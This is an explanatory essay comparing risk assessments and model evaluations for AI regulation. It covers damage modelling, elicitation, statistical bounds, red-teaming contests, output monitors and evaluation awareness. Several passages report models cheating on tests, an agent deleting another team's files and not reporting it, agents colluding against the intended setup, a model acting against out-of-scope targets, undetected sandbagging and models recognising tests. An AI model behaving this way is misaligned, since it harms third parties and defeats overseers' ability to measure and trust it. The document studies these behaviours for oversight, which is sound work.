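# Whether AI regulation should rest on risk assessments or on model evaluations

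## What model evaluations and risk assessments are

A model evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. In a risk assessment, someone identifies the harms a system could cause, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. A government that wants to check AI systems before release can require certain tests and attach consequences to the scores, or it can require a reasoned estimate of harm and keep the power to refuse release if the estimate is too high. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because people use them in more ways than any developer can list in advance.

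Model evaluations and risk assessments build on an older distinction between hazard and risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" in its risk vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word in *Risk Management* (2022). High voltage is always a hazard, but the risk from it depends on who can touch the wire and what would happen to them. ISO expresses the level of a risk as a combination of consequences and their likelihood. Its general definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", includes gains as well as losses because companies also manage risks to their profits. Safety work has a narrower definition, the probability and severity of harm, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prioritizes for frontier AI. In these terms, an AI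 model's skill at breaking into computers is a hazard, and the risk is the damage that people are likely to do with it.

### One example through both instruments

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between model evaluations and risk assessments by using test scores to estimate damage in a single case of computer crime. The scores came from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles of the kind security specialists solve in competitions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of them. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and an OpenAI coding agent had the best result, 12.5%.

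Those scores date from 2025, and newer models can do much more. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. All of these evaluation results describe the hazard quite precisely, but none of them measures how much harm the models would cause.

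To get a quantity of harm, Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's files and demand payment. They estimated four factors: how many criminal groups carry out such attacks, how often each group tries, how often an attempt succeeds, and what a success costs the victim. Multiplied together, the factors give the expected damage:

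10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 2,000 attempts, of which 128 succeed. The 6.4% success rate is the product of the chances of getting through each step, from first entry to encrypting the files. The $0.8 million is the sum of about $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom payment of about $165,000, which includes the majority of victims who pay nothing.

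This baseline figure assumes that AI gives attackers no meaningful help. To incorporate test scores, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. BountyBench scores, for instance, help estimate how often attackers get into a network at all. They also ran the exercise with a language model playing the experts. For AI at the level of 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave expected damage of about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year (the 5th to the 95th percentile). The human experts expected considerably larger increases than the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

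Even so, the arithmetic makes plain why a score and a risk can move separately. In the baseline the last step of the attack, encrypting the files beyond easy recovery, succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose small firms kept better backups and that fell to 40%. The chance of a successful attack would drop to 3.2% and the expected damage to about $51 million, if everything else stayed the same, and no model's benchmark score would have changed. The reverse can happen too. A model's score can double while the risk barely rises, if attackers cannot get hold of the model. (Murray and colleagues assume that they can.)

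### The five stages of risk management

Engineers and regulators in other industries have long had a standard order for doing this kind of work. Ziosi and colleagues, following ISO's general risk-management standard, divide the work into five stages. The right-hand column below shows how each stage might look in the ransomware case.

| Stage | What the assessor does | For ransomware attacks |
|---|---|---|
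| Planning | Sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk | Decides to cover attacks on small firms and fixes how much added damage a year would be too much |
| Identification | Finds the sources of harm and the events they could lead to | Lists the model's hacking skills, the groups that might use them and the steps of an attack |
| Analysis | Estimates likelihood and severity | Tests the model, collects crime data and estimates the damage |
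| Evaluation | Compares the estimate with the criteria | Checks the estimated damage against the limit |
| Mitigation | Reduces the risk until it is acceptable | Adds safeguards or restricts access, then repeats the analysis |

ISO uses "risk assessment" for the three middle stages. The criteria are set during planning, before the risk is estimated, and in older industries they refer to harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of measured ability at which they must take some action. They therefore compare a test result with a level of ability, where an aviation regulator would compare an estimated frequency of accidents with a tolerable one.

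The name of the fourth stage, "risk evaluation", often causes confusion because AI researchers who talk about "evaluations", or "evals", nearly always mean tests of a model. In the ISO sense, risk evaluation means comparing an estimate with a criterion, which need not involve any testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows the ISO usage, defining "risk analysis and evaluation" as determining the level of risk and comparing it against established criteria.

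Model tests belong one stage earlier, in the analysis. Ziosi and colleagues treat them as one way of gathering information and warn that on their own they "cannot express risk". The analysis also uses other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the ransomware study, lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), incident reports and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

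The assessment also determines which tests are worth running. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain in which the assessor asks what could go wrong and what would be unacceptable, turns the answers into things to measure, runs the tests, and passes the results to whoever decides whether to deploy or block the system. Workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office came to a similar view. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an evaluation is suitable only if it provides information about the risk in question, so its designers have to consider who will have access to the model and how its outputs could lead to harm. On this account, a regulator who goes straight to testing still depends on a risk assessment, because someone must have decided that hacking or biology was worth testing for.

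### Models, systems and the moment of release

The two instruments differ largely in what they examine. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with an architecture. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which people use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction and mentions content filters as another component. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5.

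The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its December test, and it notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. The test is a sensible way to find out what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but it does not measure how many attackers would get past them. The danger also depends on how well the target is defended. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

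Risk assessments usually cover the whole system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal scope of risk modelling, and includes the tools a model can use and the software that lets it work through a task in steps. Tests can also cover more than the model itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests that ask "is the model capable?" from tests that ask "is the model useful?" to someone with a purpose. Uplift studies belong to the second group. But CSET describes many of the available measures in both groups as proxies for the actual risk, as when testers study whether a model would help with a biological attack without carrying one out.

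Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a fault lay in a model or in the system around it. Sun and colleagues describe how a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible because the components they had added had drawn out the behaviour. A check of the underlying model alone might well have missed it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Those changes to the system may have left the personal data in the model.

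Timing also matters. A check before release can prevent harm altogether, but it has to rely on forecasts, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms emerge only after other companies have built a model into their products. After release, an assessor can compare the forecast with usage records, application logs and incident reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise distinguishes tests on proxy tasks from field testing under real-world conditions. Real-world evidence is better, but it sometimes comes too late to act on. For example, a developer cannot withdraw a model's parameters once it has published them for anyone to download. Developers also often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, so a check tied to public release can come after months of use.

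### What the dispute is about

In the strongest form of the case for evaluations, the test result determines whether the developer may release a model as it is. If the model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold back the release; otherwise it may go ahead. Murray and colleagues describe this "if-then" pattern as typical of current company practice. It is appealing because other people can in principle repeat a test, and nobody has to guess how many criminal gangs there are. But Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never measures risk cannot know how far its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient.

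At the opposite end, a regulator would decide based on a reasoned estimate and could refuse a model's release even where little testing exists. This suits harms that tests of a model's performance do not reveal, which Ziosi and colleagues say include risks to fundamental rights. It also relies heavily on judgement. In the ransomware estimate above, for example, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

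A weaker claim, between these, is that evaluations are one input to an assessment. Ziosi, Murray and their colleagues hold roughly this view. It leaves open what happens when the evaluation score and the risk estimate disagree. For example, a developer might offer a model with an alarming hacking score only to a few vetted security firms. A rule based on the score would stop the release or require more safeguards, but an assessor might allow it after concluding that hardly any attacker could reach the model. A model with a mediocre score could also pose a serious risk if millions of people had access and the targets were poorly defended.

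The choice between risk assessments and model evaluations depends largely on whether people can estimate the factors outside the model (attackers, access, defences, damage) well enough to improve on the evaluation score. If they can, a rule based on the score alone will block some harmless releases and permit some dangerous ones. Otherwise, adding those factors mostly gives developers and regulators more to argue about. Most current laws on frontier AI combine both, though Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 largely leave the assessment method undefined.

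## How an evaluation works and what it can show

The ransomware estimate took its benchmark scores as given. To produce a score, evaluators choose a threat, design a task that stands in for it, try to get the model to perform as well as it can, grade the results and compare them with a threshold. The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how they carry out these steps.

### From a threat to a score

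The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the institute's first year of testing, recommends building tests around specific pathways to harm. An evaluator who measures coding ability, for instance, should be able to explain how that ability could contribute to an attack on critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers work in a similar way. They pick broad areas such as biological weapons, then ask specialists how an attack would unfold.

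Evaluators cannot safely test the harm itself, so they design a proxy, a harmless task that needs the same skills. If specialists believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the proxy can be an ordinary laboratory procedure. The details of the task should match the threat. To test what an inexperienced attacker could do, the institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking task, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence that the model would do badly on the others.

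The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks and try to get round its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools, process the results and try again. The institute asks developers for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. Elicitation can inflate a score if evaluators refine their methods on the tasks they later score. The usual remedy is to refine on some tasks and test on others.

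Scoring is simple when a task has a definite end. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, and a program checks whether it has. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so specialists write a marking scheme, a language model applies it, and evaluators compare its marks with those of human experts. The institute also recommends partial marks, because when every model fails a test completely, evaluators can't see that one of them is getting close to passing. A score also needs a baseline, such as the results of human experts or earlier models on the same tasks.

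Finally, evaluators compare the result with a capability threshold. The institute aims to define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. It also writes up its methods and the form of its expected results before it receives a model, so it has less to decide under deadline pressure. Companies already organise some of their tests by threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, lists separate sets of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. The comparison is rarely mechanical, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as analysis that combines test results with expert judgement and wider context.

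Evaluations take time, and a company about to release a model has little. The AI Security Institute therefore starts with automated tests, which it considers low in accuracy. They take a few days to run, and up to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, the Institute does one or two weeks of more careful manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert attacks and studies with human participants.

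### The main types of evaluation

Question sets are the cheapest type of evaluation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks to measure how much language models help novices, and six of the eight consist of questions with short or multiple-choice answers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The format affects how much a score shows, because some formats are easier to guess. Someone guessing among five options is right 20% of the time, but someone guessing which of five statements are true is right only about 3% of the time, because there are 32 possible answers.

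Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. But a question set cannot measure whether a person with the right answer could carry it out in a laboratory, so they ran a controlled uplift study to find out.

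Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

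This trial is better evidence about novices than any question set, but it does not establish that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the data are consistent with effects ranging from a large reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

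In agent tasks, the model acts on its own, as in the AI Security Institute's December 2026 hacking test. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with no intentionally planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra breached the network in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

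Red-teaming has no fixed list of questions, so participants try whatever they think might work. In spring 2025 the institute and the testing company Gray Swan held a month-long public contest against 22 models, with 44 harmful behaviours as targets and $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) reported that about 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. In a similar contest in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model, so a red-teaming result depends heavily on who takes part.

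Tests of behavioural tendencies measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of cheating in its own hacking tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the highest rate as 14.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), and the lowest as 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute treats these rates as lower-bound estimates because it used a language model to find the cheating, and the model may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes them.

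### Why success proves more than failure

If a model breaks into a network during an evaluation, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a success as a lower bound on the model's ability. They argue that a failure does not give an upper bound, because the model may have an ability that the evaluators did not find a way to bring out.

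Their best example is a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Running the original test more often would not have revealed this ability, because it would only have measured the 5% more precisely.

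A model can also gain an ability after the test. It might be able to do most parts of a dangerous task and learn the missing one from material that a user puts in the prompt. Evaluators may also not think to test for the ability that turns out to matter. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make the results misleading.

The lower bound holds only for the task that the model completed, under the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. It will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but it might do better or worse at real attacks, which do not come from a standard set. The success must also be genuine. A head start like the one in Zero Energy weakens the evidence somewhat, and a model that looked up the answer has shown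 only that it can find answers. To catch such cases, the institute's staff read through runs by hand before it publishes results about ability.

A failed attempt to elicit a capability sets no upper bound on what a model can do, but it is still some evidence that the model lacks the capability. If specialists spend several weeks trying to get a model to help with an attack, with every safeguard off and permission to retrain it, their failure is considerably stronger evidence than a failure after an afternoon of prompting. Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators could in principle assess misuse this way. The evaluators would need to find everything attackers could get the model to do, but not everything it can do. They would therefore have to be better at elicitation than the attackers, perhaps through access to versions of the model that attackers lack.

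Barnett and Thiergart do not think current evaluations meet that condition. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, attackers have much the same access as evaluators and can spend longer using it. Evaluators can probably outdo amateur attackers but might not match a state. The argument also does not help with a model that pursues its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

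A more modest way for developers to argue for an upper limit is to compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, they infer that it is safe too. The Frontier Model Forum says this comparison is usually enough for models below the frontier. The inference depends on the earlier judgement being right, and on general benchmarks tracking dangerous abilities closely enough to reveal an improvement in one narrow area. The comparison is of little use for a model that scores higher than all its predecessors, which is the case governments worry about most.

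Any result also goes out of date. The AI Security Institute recommends new tests when a developer adds tools to a model or when outsiders discover better ways of eliciting its abilities. Some company policies treat weak results as a sign that it is safe to train a somewhat larger model, on the assumption that lesser abilities will appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart reply that both kinds could appear at the same time, or that both could appear between one test and the next.

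### What a clean record proves

Statistics can supply an upper bound on something narrower, which is how often a model fails under fixed conditions. Suppose a developer tests whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, runs n trials and sees no failure. Let p be the true chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

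(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not show that. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day.

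| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A few thousand may be plenty for a nuisance such as rude language. But if one failure could contribute to many deaths, that is too few, since even 3 million trials without a failure can't rule out one a day. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

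The calculation also works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. (The shortcut 3/n is slightly off with so few runs and would give 75%.) So a dozen runs can show that a model can usually do something, but showing that it almost never does something can take millions.

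The assumption that trials are independent is hard to meet. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run 30 times each, and each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information. The developer has effectively tested only 100 prompts, and the upper bound is 3%, thirty times what it would be if all 3,000 trials were independent.

The test conditions must also match actual use, but they seldom match it well. Ordinary users write prompts that the evaluators did not think of, and attackers search for prompts that work. In the November red-teaming contest, attacks on the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, according to Gray Swan. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

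### Comparing models and checking claims

Despite these limits, evaluations have a practical advantage over most other evidence about AI because other people can run the same test, on the same model or on a competitor's. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, is a current example. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

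Gray Swan runs every model through the same 25 scenarios, with repeats, and averages the results. It has published figures for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
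| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, because Faisal's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a margin of that size could not explain the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The figures also show large differences between models from the same company, which a customer or regulator could hardly learn from the company's reputation.

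The ranking holds only for this kind of misbehaviour. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of the tracker's benchmarks, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The percentages do not apply to everyday work, because they depend on the 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose. They also cannot be compared with the institute's July figures for cheating, because the two organisations used different tasks and definitions.

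Most public safety data comes from developers, so outside testing of this kind fills a gap, but it involves compromises. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. This keeps the comparison fair but prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly. The company pays for the public tests itself. AI developers also hire it to evaluate their models privately, but it has written rules on conflicts of interest. A government body has fewer commercial ties, but it needs the developer's cooperation to get access to a model before release with its safeguards off. The AI Security Institute also considered the science too immature for its tests to certify a system as safe.

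Outside testers can reach much firmer conclusions when they try to prove a developer wrong. If a company says that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, one genuine success refutes the claim. Claims about rates are almost as easy to refute. Suppose a company says that its chatbot gives out dangerous instructions less than once in 10,000 requests, and an outside team gets three failures in 1,000 independent trials under the same conditions. If the company were right, three or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 6,000 such tests.

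## Why evaluation results can mislead

An evaluation score depends on the test as well as the model. Some of the resulting errors are ordinary measurement problems, which careful evaluators know how to reduce, but others get worse as models improve.

### Weak elicitation

An evaluator who gives a model poor tools, few attempts or little computing time will underestimate what it can do, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10). Extra attempts help an attacker more if the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has succeeded, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

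A test can also miss what several copies of a model could do together. In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, these agents reached milestones they could not have reached individually. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of computing for their reasoning. A score for one agent with an ordinary computing budget would have understated what the group could do.

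Because refusals can also hide an ability, OpenAI counts them as successes when it calculates a cautious upper estimate of what a model can do. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary that quotes this policy, argues that the few large gains in Astra's biology results are probably artefacts of the adjustment. The adjustment corrects only for refusals, so a wrong answer still counts as a failure even if the model gave it because the evaluators prompted it badly.

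### Sensitivity to prompts and scoring

Small changes in the instructions can greatly change an evaluation's result. The AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Both figures are useful, but they describe different situations, and someone who saw only the second would not know that the rate was about thirty times higher under the original instructions.

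Formatting details that no human reader would notice can change a model's score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that a model may fail badly if the test's prompt format differs from the one in its training, and that differences in spacing can shift performance a lot. A low score may therefore reflect a formatting mistake in the test.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to eWeek's July 2026 report on the test, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure. If METR counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. Neither rule is clearly right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do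 the task but might have done it honestly if there had been no shortcut.

Evaluators can deal with much of this by fixing the scoring rules beforehand, trying several versions of each prompt and publishing the results for every version. They also need to read the transcripts. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* considers this perhaps the most important part of the work and says teams often skip it.

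### Leaked questions and worn-out benchmarks

If a model saw the test questions during training, it may reproduce the answers without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Evaluators call this contamination. It can also happen during the test if the model has web access. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard-to-find facts whose answers had leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and obtained the answers.

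A benchmark also saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known software flaws. That score shows that the model can do the hardest task in the set, but not how much more it can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests that frontier models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and considers one useless from the start if the best model already scores 80%.

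Public benchmarks can leak into training data, so the usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI did this for Astra. It built an internal test from recently disclosed, serious vulnerabilities, and Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new test therefore revealed an ability that a perfect score on the old one could not.

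Replacing tests makes it harder to follow progress over time, though. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them, and it warns readers more generally not to compare scores across its safety documents. If a law named a particular benchmark, lawmakers would face the same choice between keeping a saturated test and replacing it, which would lose the comparison with earlier models.

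### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Many AI tests have poor construct validity because they use tasks that nobody does in real life. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor that their elbow hurts and then asks the doctor to choose option C. A high score on multiple-choice medical questions might mean that a model is good at medicine, or mainly that it is good at multiple-choice tests.

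A more basic problem is that some tasks in an evaluation may be impossible. Before July 2026, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. METR found that some tasks were impossible because the flaw to be exploited did not allow the attack that the task demanded, so a model's failure on them reveals nothing about its hacking ability. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, and it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a task is possible.

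Good results can be just as misleading. OpenAI tests how easily a second AI model, the monitor, can detect misbehaviour from a model's actions. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always because it behaved better. On one set of tasks, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding them. On another, most of the difference came from two of Sol's runs that the monitor had misjudged. OpenAI found both problems by examining individual runs, and concluded that the second difference was not a meaningful improvement.

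Evaluators can make results less misleading by having experts confirm that each task is solvable and by using real work, such as bug reports, instead of puzzles. Broad abilities such as "reasoning" are harder to test because researchers have no widely accepted definition of them, even in humans.

### The gap between a score and real harm

A test can accurately measure an ability and still predict little about harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. But in a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI made no significant difference to how many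 people completed the core tasks.

These were different studies with different participants, so comparing them does not show exactly how much of the benefit is lost between written tasks and laboratory work. Still, a novice needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a written protocol. The gap between written and practical performance is smaller in computer crime, where the whole operation takes place online.

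The importance of a score also depends on who uses the model. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 working viruses. The work required experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the same ability might matter greatly to a well-equipped laboratory but hardly at all to a beginner.

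CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Such comparisons are better than question sets, but human trials are slow, and evaluators still have to infer the last steps of an attack from a proxy.

### What evaluators miss when they see only outputs

Outside evaluators often get what Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further. Their paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argues that more access would reduce false negatives, in which evaluators fail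 to detect a dangerous ability. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An evaluator who saw only the final answers might have counted some of those cases as successes.

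Models' written reasoning has since become less reliable. Astra tends to write less of it than GPT-5.6 Sol and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected. Because OpenAI asked for this behaviour, the result is evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it tends to do, but it still weakens the kind of check that METR used on GPT-5.

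Companies have reasons to restrict access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or information that would help attackers, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. They propose black-box access for minor updates, and white-box access when a model is a large advance or when the decision to release it depends on the result.

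### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read the model's written reasoning and count the runs in which it mentions that it might be in a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 made such remarks unprompted in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. A later figure was 20.6%.

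This method misses cases where a model recognizes a test but does not write that down. Anthropic therefore also uses interpretability tools to examine a model's internal states. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for four Claude models. The table lists them below Apollo's counts of written remarks by OpenAI's models.

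| Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Written remarks about a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written remarks about a test | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Written remarks about a test | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Recognition that shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Recognition that shaped a choice | 35% |
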